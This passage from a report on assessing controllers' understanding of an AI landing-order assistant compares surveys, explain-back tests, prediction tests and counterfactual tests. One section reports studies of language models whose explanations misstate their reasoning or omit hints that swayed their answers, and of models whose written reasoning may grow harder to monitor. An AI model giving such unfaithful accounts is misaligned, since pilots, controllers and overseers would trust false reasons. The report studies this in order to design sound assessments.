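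| What it would do if the facts changed | Predicts the order if the jet were two minutes further away | Predicts the effect on delays if every gap had to be 30 seconds longer |
| Whether to accept the output | Accepts sound orders and rejects seeded errors, with a reason each time | Judges from a month of rejections whether the assistant or its users have changed |

The controller deals with one order at a time and the supervisor with patterns, so each could do badly on the other's test and still do their own job well. The National Academies define team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. If the supervisor learns that the wind sensor has failed and the controller does not, the team lacks that awareness. An assessor might therefore add a statement on handover, requiring the supervisor to tell the controllers about a new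 limit before the next arrival.

None of the statements requires anyone to explain how the machine-learning model works internally. Theis and colleagues found that end users need information about a model's results and behaviour, while developers need information about its internal operations.

Each statement also needs a correct answer to score against, and some answers are easier to get than others. The log shows what the output was. The assessor can find out what the assistant would propose if the facts changed by running it on the changed facts. Scoring whether to accept an order would require experienced controllers to agree in advance on which orders are sound, and they may not always agree. The reason for a particular swap is the hardest answer to get, because the assessor needs to know why the assistant actually proposed it.

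### Correct predictions from a wrong idea

Suppose the assistant puts a small aircraft ahead of a heavy one whenever this avoids a long gap, and otherwise goes by arrival time. After watching it for a few months, a controller concludes that it favours small aircraft. The assessor then asks the controller to predict what the assistant will do in 100 cases. In 90 of them, a small aircraft is competing with a heavy one, and the controller gets them all right. In the other ten, a small aircraft is competing with a medium one that is nearer, and the controller gets them all wrong because the assistant puts the medium one first. The controller has the wrong idea of how the assistant works but still scores 90 percent.

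The mistake does little harm while the traffic stays the same. But if an airline with medium-sized aircraft starts flying to the airport, the controller will start to mistake sound orders for faults and may report them. The mistake may also hide a real fault. If the assistant began to favour small aircraft for no good reason, this controller would think it was working normally.

An assessor can guard against this by choosing cases in which a plausible wrong idea would lead to a wrong prediction, and scoring those cases separately. Here the controller would get none out of ten. The assessor could find plausible wrong ideas by first asking a few controllers to explain their predictions. Engineers have the same trouble with machine-learning models, which can give correct outputs for the wrong reasons. Theis and colleagues describe a technique for tracing an output to the parts of the input that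 influenced it, which can expose such cases.

### Knowing the logic and missing the error

Another controller can list everything the assistant uses, explain why a light aircraft needs a longer gap behind a heavy one, and name old wind data as a danger. But the next day, the controller accepts the assistant's proposed sequence of aircraft when the wind reading is ten minutes old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their apartment experiments.

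A good mental model doesn't help if the controller fails to apply it at the right moment. The controller may have missed the age of the reading because it was in small print at the edge of the screen. They may have seen it but not connected it to the arrival times. Or they may have made the connection and accepted the order anyway, because changing it would have meant replanning six aircraft. The first problem calls for a better display, and the second for practice with examples. In the third case the controller already understood, so more teaching would not help.

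This controller would pass a written test but fail a test of acceptance. The test of acceptance fits EXP-12 better, because EXP-12 is about judging whether a decision is appropriate. But a controller who rejects every order would catch every seeded error, so the test also needs plenty of sound orders, and the assessor has to count wrongly rejected ones as failures. The written questions are still worth keeping, because the difference between the two scores helps to locate the problem.

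### Explanations that misdescribe the system

A user can also fully understand an explanation that is wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the calculations inside the company's language model, Claude, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method people learn at school, carrying the 1. A user who learned that explanation would still be mistaken about how Claude added the numbers.

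EASA addresses this problem in objective EXP-17, which calls for the applicant to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. EASA describes how an applicant might meet each objective from EXP-11 to EXP-16, but doesn't do so for EXP-17 or define "validity". It also links other objectives, but not EXP-17, to item G4.g, on explaining decisions to end users. This is a serious gap because an invalid explanation could still meet the requirements for clarity, detail and timing.

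The problem can also arise without a language model. In the Alicante prototype, one program calculates the sequence and a separate set of rules generates the explanation. The runway time in the standard phrase comes straight from the optimiser, so that part should be valid even if it explains little. An explanation of why two aircraft swapped places is more likely to be wrong. For example, a rule that attributed a swap to any change of speed shortly before it would sometimes give the wrong cause. Designers may have to choose between a fuller explanation and a short one that they can trace to the calculation.

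Language models make the choice harder because they produce fluent reasons for almost anything. They are also getting closer to being used in the cockpit. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first targets.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning before they answered,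 but in only about 28.6 percent of their answers. This difference matters in a cockpit because a pilot would probably see only the answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results almost 13 percentage points apart.

Asking models to be more open has side effects. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a similar test of 11 models, which mentioned the hints in 20.7 percent of trials. Those trials include ones in which the hint made no difference to the answer, so the low rate overstates how often models conceal a hint's influence. When instructed to report any hints, the models did so every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. A pilot would then have to work out which of the reported influences were real.

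The picture is better if the question is whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

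gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 0.3. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

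However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who had understood its explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't.

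An explanation can leave something out and still be accurate in what it does say. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites work suggesting that a model may omit a hint that influenced its answer because it had too little compute to write everything down. The difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one matters to a developer, because the incomplete one may be easier to fix. It matters less to a pilot, who lacks the missing fact either way.

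Explanations may also become more or less valid when the supplier installs a newer model. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how stages of model development at OpenAI affect written reasoning. They found that better basic training made models better at solving problems without writing any reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning could make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. An applicant who had shown that one model's explanations were valid could not assume the same of its successor's.

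If the assessor copied the answer key from the manual or from the assistant's explanations, a controller who had learned a false explanation would get full marks. It is safer to score predictions against what the assistant actually does when the facts change. The assessor can also compare controllers who saw the explanations with others who did not. If those who saw them can repeat them accurately but predict the assistant's behaviour worse than the others, the applicant should investigate the explanations before sending anyone back for training.

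## Why users' own reports are weak evidence

EASA gives no evidence for its remark that there is "no way to survey but to assess" understanding, so anyone defending it has to supply the argument. A controller who answers "yes, I understand the assistant" is relying on their own idea of how it works, which is what the question is meant to test. A wrong idea feels like a right one until something contradicts it. The controller who believed that the assistant favours small aircraft would say "I understand" in good faith, and most of the traffic would seem to confirm that belief. People can report only the gaps they have noticed in their understanding, and the unnoticed ones are probably more dangerous because few people double-check what they think they know.

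This argument shows only that people's self-reports can miss gaps in their understanding. If people noticed nearly all of these gaps, a questionnaire would be good enough. The case against surveys therefore depends on how often and how badly people misjudge their understanding.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work in more depth than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read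 an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at first.

People overestimated their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capitals, and procedures, such as how to cook pasta, less than their understanding of how things work. A controller may therefore judge correctly whether they can operate the landing-order assistant but still overestimate how well they understand why it swaps two aircraft. Professional experience may not prevent this overconfidence, since researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

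*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the likely reasons people overestimate how well they understand a system. People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. They also have no clear idea what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how far theirs falls short, and they rarely have to give one in daily life. This could easily apply to a controller who knows that the assistant uses the wind, the aircraft types and the runway times, but has never had to explain how it combines them.

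Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. A controller who claims to understand the assistant may only mean, perhaps correctly, that they can use it. A more precise question would fix this, but it would not help when a controller has a definite but mistaken idea of the mechanism.

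Chance is another possible explanation. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, it accounts for some of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their skills, though how much is debated. Regression to the mean seems a weaker objection here because the whole group's average rating falls, and chance alone should raise about as many ratings as it lowers.

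The same essay suggests that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up, including by asking an AI system. If so, the on-request explanations that EASA wants under EXP-16 could make users more confident without teaching them anything.

### The same illusion with AI explanations

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary website and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the system's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Colours showed how far each fact about the borrower, such as a bad credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and another 107 alone online.

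Both groups rated their understanding four times on a scale from 1 to 7. Between ratings, they wrote down how they thought the system worked and took an eight-question test on what it would predict.

| | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Self-rating after writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Self-rating after taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
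| Self-rating after seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 (1.86 by guessing) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Participants got more than five of the eight questions wrong on average, but taking the test hardly changed their ratings. The online group lowered theirs only when the researchers showed them the correct answers. This supports the argument that people can't report gaps they don't know about.

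Writing an explanation of the system lowered self-ratings in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it. The online group spent about seven minutes and showed no clear drop. Asking controllers to explain the assistant before they rate themselves probably produces more honest ratings only if they put real effort into the explanation. They are unlikely to do that on a compulsory form at the end of a night shift.

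The participants understood more than their scores suggest. For most questions, they had to place a borrower's risk in one of five bands, such as 0 to 20 percent, and their answers were off by little more than one band on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the facts, and someone could understand this and still choose the wrong band. They were also laypeople with less than an hour's practice. A controller will have months, but practice corrects a wrong idea only if the controller finds out when it has led to a mistake.

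### Preferring the less useful explanation

Self-reports can mislead an applicant even when they are used only to choose between two designs. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that the better explanation did not get the higher rating. Overrating alone does not explain this, because users could overrate their understanding of both designs and still rate the better one higher.

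Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system that was right 75 percent of the time gave them a recommendation. Of the 102 people whose answers the researchers kept, 65 also saw explanations. For half of the meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised, and for the other half it showed four photographs of meals the system had identified as similar.

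Most participants (63 percent) preferred the system that listed ingredients, and similar majorities trusted it more and found it more helpful. But when the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 percent of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63 percent with the photographs. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ between the two. In one case the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake. The researchers suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people trusted the system instead.

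The preference also depended on what people were doing. In a separate experiment with the same photographs, 183 participants predicted the system's decisions instead of judging the meals themselves. This time 62 percent preferred the photographs. They predicted equally well with both explanations, so neither their preferences nor their predictions matched the results of the first experiment. An assessor who uses a prediction test instead of a questionnaire may therefore still miss a difference that matters at work.

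Self-reports in this study correctly indicated that explanations helped. Participants who saw explanations felt they understood the recommendations better than those who saw none, and they also gave more correct answers (74 percent against 68). But the ratings were misleading about which explanation was more useful when the system made a mistake, and those are the cases that matter for continuous safety assessment.

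Ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. This is a problem for regulators because the applicant writes the explanations and benefits from good ratings. Even an honest design team that keeps whichever version its test users like best could arrive at a persuasive explanation without checking whether it helps.

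### What pilots said and what they knew

None of these participants were aviation professionals. The closest evidence on professionals is over 30 years old and concerns automation that did not learn from data. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report a survey of airline pilots, first published in 1992, and a simulator study, published in a journal in 1994. Both dealt with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly a programmed route and has many modes for controlling speed and height.

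The researchers sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Forty-five percent agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand, while 39 percent disagreed. About two thirds of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed, meaning they believed they understood them all.

In the simulator study, 20 pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. But just before they set off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out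 that step, including at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots. One of the four who got it right did not know why the step was necessary.

The pilots had other gaps in their knowledge. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. After the flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

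Sarter and Woods saw "some indication" that pilots were overconfident, because the problems were more numerous and more serious than the survey answers had led them to expect. Their caution is reasonable, because they did not match each pilot's survey answers with the same pilot's performance. We can't tell how many of the 16 who made this mistake would have claimed to understand everything, and any who admitted to gaps would have been right about themselves. The researchers had also chosen situations they knew to be troublesome, so the error rate is a poor guide to ordinary flights. Still, if the simulator pilots had been typical of those who replied to the survey, 39 percent would have denied having any gaps, and 80 percent got the abandoned take-off wrong. Those groups add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of the pilots would have been in both.

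The study's account of why such gaps last is more convincing. Pilots can stick to a few methods they know well and avoid the rest of the system. Situations that would expose a wrong idea are rare, and the displays give little feedback when those situations arise. The same could happen with the landing-order assistant. A controller who rejects every puzzling order and sequences the aircraft by hand will keep the traffic safe but never find out whether the rejected orders were sound.

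Survey results are also hard to interpret without a test of what the respondents understand. In the 1980s Earl Wiener had given Boeing 757 pilots the same statement about modes and features, and only about 20 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed. These pilots may have understood their aircraft better than the 737 pilots did, or may only have believed they understood it better.

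### What surveys are good for

A person's own answer is the best evidence on some questions. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports EASA's survey of 231 aviation professionals, who rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI on scales from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.58 for comfort, 4.28 for trust and 4.34 for acceptance. When EASA (2025) announced the results, it called the average of all three, 4.4, "acceptance".

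A survey is a proper way to measure comfort, because controllers can't be mistaken about feeling uncomfortable. The lowest comfort rating (3.62) was for an AI system that took over the controller's role, since respondents expected to lose their skills and to be unable to step in if it failed. The highest (5.17) was for a system that assigned airlines to airport terminals, a task that has little to do with safety. Berlenga also asked people who had given low acceptance ratings what would change their minds. A developer could use the answers to decide what to fix or explain first.

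The ratings cannot show whether controllers would lose their skills, or whether the respondents understood the systems they were judging. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI in aviation at 3.52 out of 5 and their team's at 3.01. People who answer a survey about AI may know more than their colleagues, but the survey did not test their knowledge. EASA distributed the survey partly through its own AI community, so the respondents may not represent the profession.

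Surveys also have practical advantages. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots but put only 20 through the simulator. An air navigation service provider could question all its controllers in a week without taking anyone off shift, although the 15 percent response rate in 1992 suggests that many wouldn't answer.

Users' reports can also uncover problems that a test designer would not think of. Besides asking for ratings, Sarter and Woods asked pilots to describe times when the automation had surprised them. Pilots gave 54 reports of the system rejecting their entries because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, each of which required some data in a different format. Some of these problems had contributed to aircraft missing their assigned altitude. A simulator running a single version would never have revealed them. The researchers then used the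 reported problems to design the simulator flight, which was much of the reason the test succeeded.

Users' reports of confusion are better evidence than their claims to understand. If a controller writes "I don't know why it keeps putting the turboprops last", there is almost certainly something worth investigating in the assistant, the explanation or the training. A comment of "no problems" could mean that there were none or that the controller missed them. Asking users when the assistant last surprised them is therefore more useful than asking how well they understand it.

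### Confidence beside a scored answer

A self-rating becomes much more informative when it applies to an answer that somebody can mark. Suppose an assessor shows a controller 40 landing orders. For each one, the controller decides whether it is sound and states how likely they are to be right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty. The Brier score measures how far these statements were from the results:

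Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of answers and p is the stated confidence, written as a fraction. The outcome o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is an average error, so lower is better. Someone who says 50 percent every time gets 0.25, no matter how many answers are right.

A controller might be right 60 percent of the time but always claim 90 percent confidence. Each right answer then has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81. The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always claiming 50 percent. Claiming 60 percent would lower the average to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the gap between the controller's claimed confidence and actual accuracy.

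| Each controller gets 24 of 40 answers right | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always claims 90% | 0.33 |
| Always claims 60% | 0.24 |
| Claims 90% on ten answers (nine right) and 50% on the other thirty (15 right) | 0.21 |

The controller in the last row knows no more than the others by the usual count, but can tell which answers are reliable. At work, this controller could act on the few clear cases and check the rest or ask a colleague.

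Under this scoring, overstating or understating one's confidence increases the expected error. A controller who has a 60 percent chance of being right and reports a probability of p can expect an error of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is smallest when p is 0.6. An ordinary questionnaire has no such safeguard, because respondents can tick the highest box without penalty.

The Brier score should not replace the count of right answers, because it combines how often people are right with how well they judge their own accuracy. A controller who is right 90 percent of the time but claims only 60 percent confidence is badly underconfident, yet scores 0.18, better than anyone in the table. An assessor should therefore also report accuracy and average confidence separately. The formula requires confidence as a percentage. Chromik and colleagues asked for it in words, from "very unconfident" to "very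 confident", so their answers do not fit the formula, but they still allowed a comparison between groups. The online participants were more confident than the moderated ones, although their predictions were further from the correct answers.

Individual wrong answers may be the most useful thing to look at. When a controller gives a wrong answer with 90 percent confidence, the assessor has found a gap in understanding that a survey would probably have missed. A survey might have found the gap if the controller was unsure, because they already knew about it. Someone who is unsure about a landing order may also check the age of the wind reading, whereas someone who is confident and wrong sees no reason to.

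## Testing knowledge and prediction outside live scenarios

An assessor can test much of a controller's understanding of an AI assistant without a simulator, using recorded traffic and a copy of the assistant. The assessor can ask the controller to answer factual questions, explain one of the assistant's past decisions, predict what it will propose for new traffic, or predict how a proposal will change when one fact changes. People who do well on one of these tests sometimes do badly on another, so the choice of test matters.

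### Questions about facts

To prepare a factual test, the assessor lists what the assistant uses, what it ignores and where it stops being reliable. The assessor then checks each answer by running the assistant, since the manual may be out of date. One question could be whether the assistant stops proposing orders when the wind sensor fails, keeps using the last reading, or switches to wind reports from the aircraft. If it keeps using the last reading, a controller who thinks it switches has no reason to check how old the reading is.

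The wrong options in a multiple-choice test should be things people believe. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) wrote 26 questions about self-driving cars and took some of the right and wrong options from answers people gave in their own words in preliminary studies. The score is the share of correct answers, but the assessor should also look at which wrong options each person chose.

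The same researchers tested whether explanations helped people understand particular incidents. They had 83 people watch videos of crashes and near-crashes and take a multiple-choice quiz after each one. Those who also read an explanation of each incident had a median score of 65.07, against 56.74 for those who only watched. Another group, who could ask a chatbot questions but got no explanation first, scored 58.33. Only 42 percent of their questions were about what had happened in the video. EASA's objective on explanations at the user's request (EXP-16) has the same weakness, because users must know what to ask.

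The higher scores may reflect little more than memory. The explanations and the quiz answers both came from experts' notes on the incidents, so people could do well by remembering what they had just read. They also could not have learned anything about an AI's decisions, because the videos came from a study of human drivers, although the researchers presented them as recordings from an autonomous vehicle.

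An assessor can make memorising less useful by asking about situations. For example, the assessor could describe four events, including a pilot's radio call about a sick passenger, and ask which would change the assistant's proposed order. This is better than asking "Does the assistant receive radio calls?", because anyone can memorise the answer to that.

### Explaining a decision back

In an explain-back test, the controller explains one of the AI assistant's past decisions to an examiner. The examiner might replay the traffic up to the moment when the assistant moved a small jet ahead of a heavy aircraft. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving people some structure, because they may not express their understanding well unaided. The examiner could ask for the main steps in the assistant's reasoning, and then for situations where it might go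 wrong.

To score a user's explanation of a decision, the assessor has an expert explain the same decision and splits the expert's explanation into separate statements. Hoffman and colleagues identify ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements in a short explanation of a car's cruise control. They then compare the user's explanation with the expert's.

Suppose the expert's account of the swap contains six statements, such as "a light aircraft needs a longer gap behind a heavy one", and the controller's account contains five. Four of the controller's statements match the expert's, but the fifth, that the assistant favours small aircraft, is false. The controller's account is 67 percent complete (four of six) and 80 percent accurate (four of five). The assessor should report both figures and the false statement, which probably predicts the controller's future mistakes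 better than either percentage.

Marking answers takes judgement. In the experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, two people independently sorted 200 written answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern found. They agreed on 173, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.745, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the other 27 by discussion. Most of these answers were short, and a controller's ten-minute account would leave more room for disagreement.

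The experiment also shows that people can predict an AI's decisions without being able to explain them. Participants saw curves with a highlighted region and learned, over 20 practice rounds with feedback, to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. They then predicted 20 new cases without feedback. The highlighting was accurate for 51 participants, and 23 of these got at least 16 of the 20 right. Only 12 of the 23 could state the AI's rule, which was based on a peak or a valley in the region. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported none.

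Almost half of the good predictors would therefore have failed an explain-back test. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, which could easily happen to an experienced controller. Others may have been using a wrong idea that happened to work. It was rarer for someone to state the rule correctly but predict badly, since 12 of the 14 who stated it correctly also predicted well.

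### Predicting the output for a new case

Prediction tests of this kind go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a stricter way to compare explanations than asking whether they looked reasonable. In their forward simulation test, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output "regardless of the true output". A controller who correctly predicts a mistake by the landing-order assistant therefore gets the mark.

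They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Both tests were for judging explanations, so a researcher can pool answers from a whole group. An assessor who uses them to judge people needs enough answers from each person.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built the first versions of these tests that isolated the effect of the explanation. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

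In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

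The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the students saw explanations. Each answer counts toward two figures, one for its type of data and one for its type of test.

| What the explanation showed | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| How much each feature counted (LIME) | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
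| A rule that nearly fixes the output (Anchor) | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| A similar known case (Prototype) | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Step-by-step edits that flip the output (Decision Boundary) | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| All of these together (Composite) | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the gains from LIME on the income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so even these two are modest evidence. The margins of error were also wide, and the true gain from LIME on the income records could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 points.

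The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income records was almost the same. The students gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations did not clearly help.

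Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the controller's task in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, without explaining the algorithm. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, much as a controller might predict which of two aircraft the assistant will put first.

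People predicted well when the algorithm ranked posts by a single idea they recognised and applied that idea as they would. If any of these three conditions failed, they did little better than guess. Complexity mattered less than one might expect, since people could predict some algorithms built on large language models but not some that only counted words.

This is encouraging for developers but a problem for assessors. If the assistant usually orders aircraft as a controller would, the controller can predict its choices by asking "what would I do?" and score well without knowing anything about it. A high score would then be misleading about the cases where the two would choose different orders.

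### Changing one fact

A counterfactual test for the assistant starts with a recorded case and its output. The assessor changes one fact, such as putting the jet two minutes further from the runway, and runs the assistant again to get the correct answer. The controller sees the original case and the change, then predicts the new order. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, the controller would instead say how much later the jet would have to be for the heavy aircraft to go first. If the answer is 70 seconds, a controller who says 80 has a good idea of how the assistant works, because hardly anyone would get that close by guessing.

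An assessor could get very different scores from the same group of controllers depending on how the test questions differ from the examples they have seen. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people the language model GPT-4's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a related yes/no question, not give their own. When the new question made a small change of quantity, such as replacing "all" with "some", people were right 82 percent of the time even without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the old question, they were right only 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

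In this study, explanations raised participants' overall accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because a plausible detail in the explanation persuaded them. The study was small, but air traffic managers would not want explanations that greatly increase confidence and barely improve accuracy.

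If such tests are meant to assess end users, end users have to take them, although using language models instead would be much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass the explanation. Hong and Roth also tested language models, on a wider set of questions than they gave people. Explanations raised the weaker model's average accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with two for people. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions matched only about 60 percent of the time.

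### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recorded traffic would make a poor test, because the assistant will mostly propose what any controller would. The assessor should deliberately include cases where the two differ. Some should be sound but surprising, like the swap that avoids a long gap, and others should be mistakes that the assistant really makes. Hase and Bansal similarly balanced their cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, which meant that students who always gave the true answer would have scored 50 percent.

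Counterfactual cases need balance too. Half of the changes should alter the order and half should leave it alone, since people may simply repeat their original answer. The changed cases should also be possible. Hase and Bansal used an algorithm to edit reviews, and one edited review described a film as "vibrant with devoid events". The equivalent for the assistant would be a heavy aircraft relabelled as a light one but still flying a heavy aircraft's approach speed. The assistant will propose an order for such traffic, but a controller has no particular reason to know which one.

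The explanation must not contain the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's output, so anyone could copy it. The standard phrase in the Alicante prototype has the same problem because it gives runway times, which anyone could sort to get the sequence. The assessor can avoid this by explaining the practice cases but not the test cases. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on screen because it concerns the original traffic.

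The test cases must also be new to the controller, who could otherwise pass by remembering the practice cases. Recent traffic from the same airport is a convenient source, as long as the controller wasn't on shift at the time.

Some explanations imply nothing about the changed case. For instance, an explanation that mentions only the gap behind a heavy aircraft doesn't indicate what the AI would do if the wind changed. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) leaves such cases out when scoring how well an explanation predicts the model. Hase and Bansal required people to answer every case, so that an explanation could not score well by covering only a few. Someone assessing controllers should probably also require every answer, but mark in advance the cases the explanation doesn't cover, because a wrong answer on those may be due to the explanation rather than the controller.

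### Scoring 24 landing orders

Suppose the test has 24 cases, and in each the controller predicts which of two aircraft the assistant will put first. The controller gets 18 right, or 75 percent. Someone who knew nothing would get about 12 by guessing, so the assessor applies a correction:

corrected score = (p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Here p is the share of correct answers and g is the share expected from guessing. With p at 0.75 and g at 0.5, the corrected score is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. Someone who knew 12 of the answers and guessed the other 12, getting six right, would get this score. With three aircraft to choose from, g would be one third, and the same 75 percent would give a corrected score of 0.625.

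The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random, but controllers will more likely fall back on their own judgement. If the assistant agreed with that judgement in 18 of the 24 cases, a controller who knew nothing about it could score 75 percent. The assessor can deal with this by including 12 cases where the two agree and 12 where they differ, and scoring them separately:

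| | Correct | Share correct | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees with a sensible controller | 11 of 12 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Assistant differs from a sensible controller | 7 of 12 | 58% | 0.17 |
| All cases | 18 of 24 | 75% | 0.50 |

The overall score does not show that this controller is close to guessing whenever the assistant does something unexpected. A score below zero on those cases would suggest a definite wrong idea, since ignorance alone should give about zero. The pass mark depends on how much evidence the assessor needs. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, and the reason may show what the wrong idea is.

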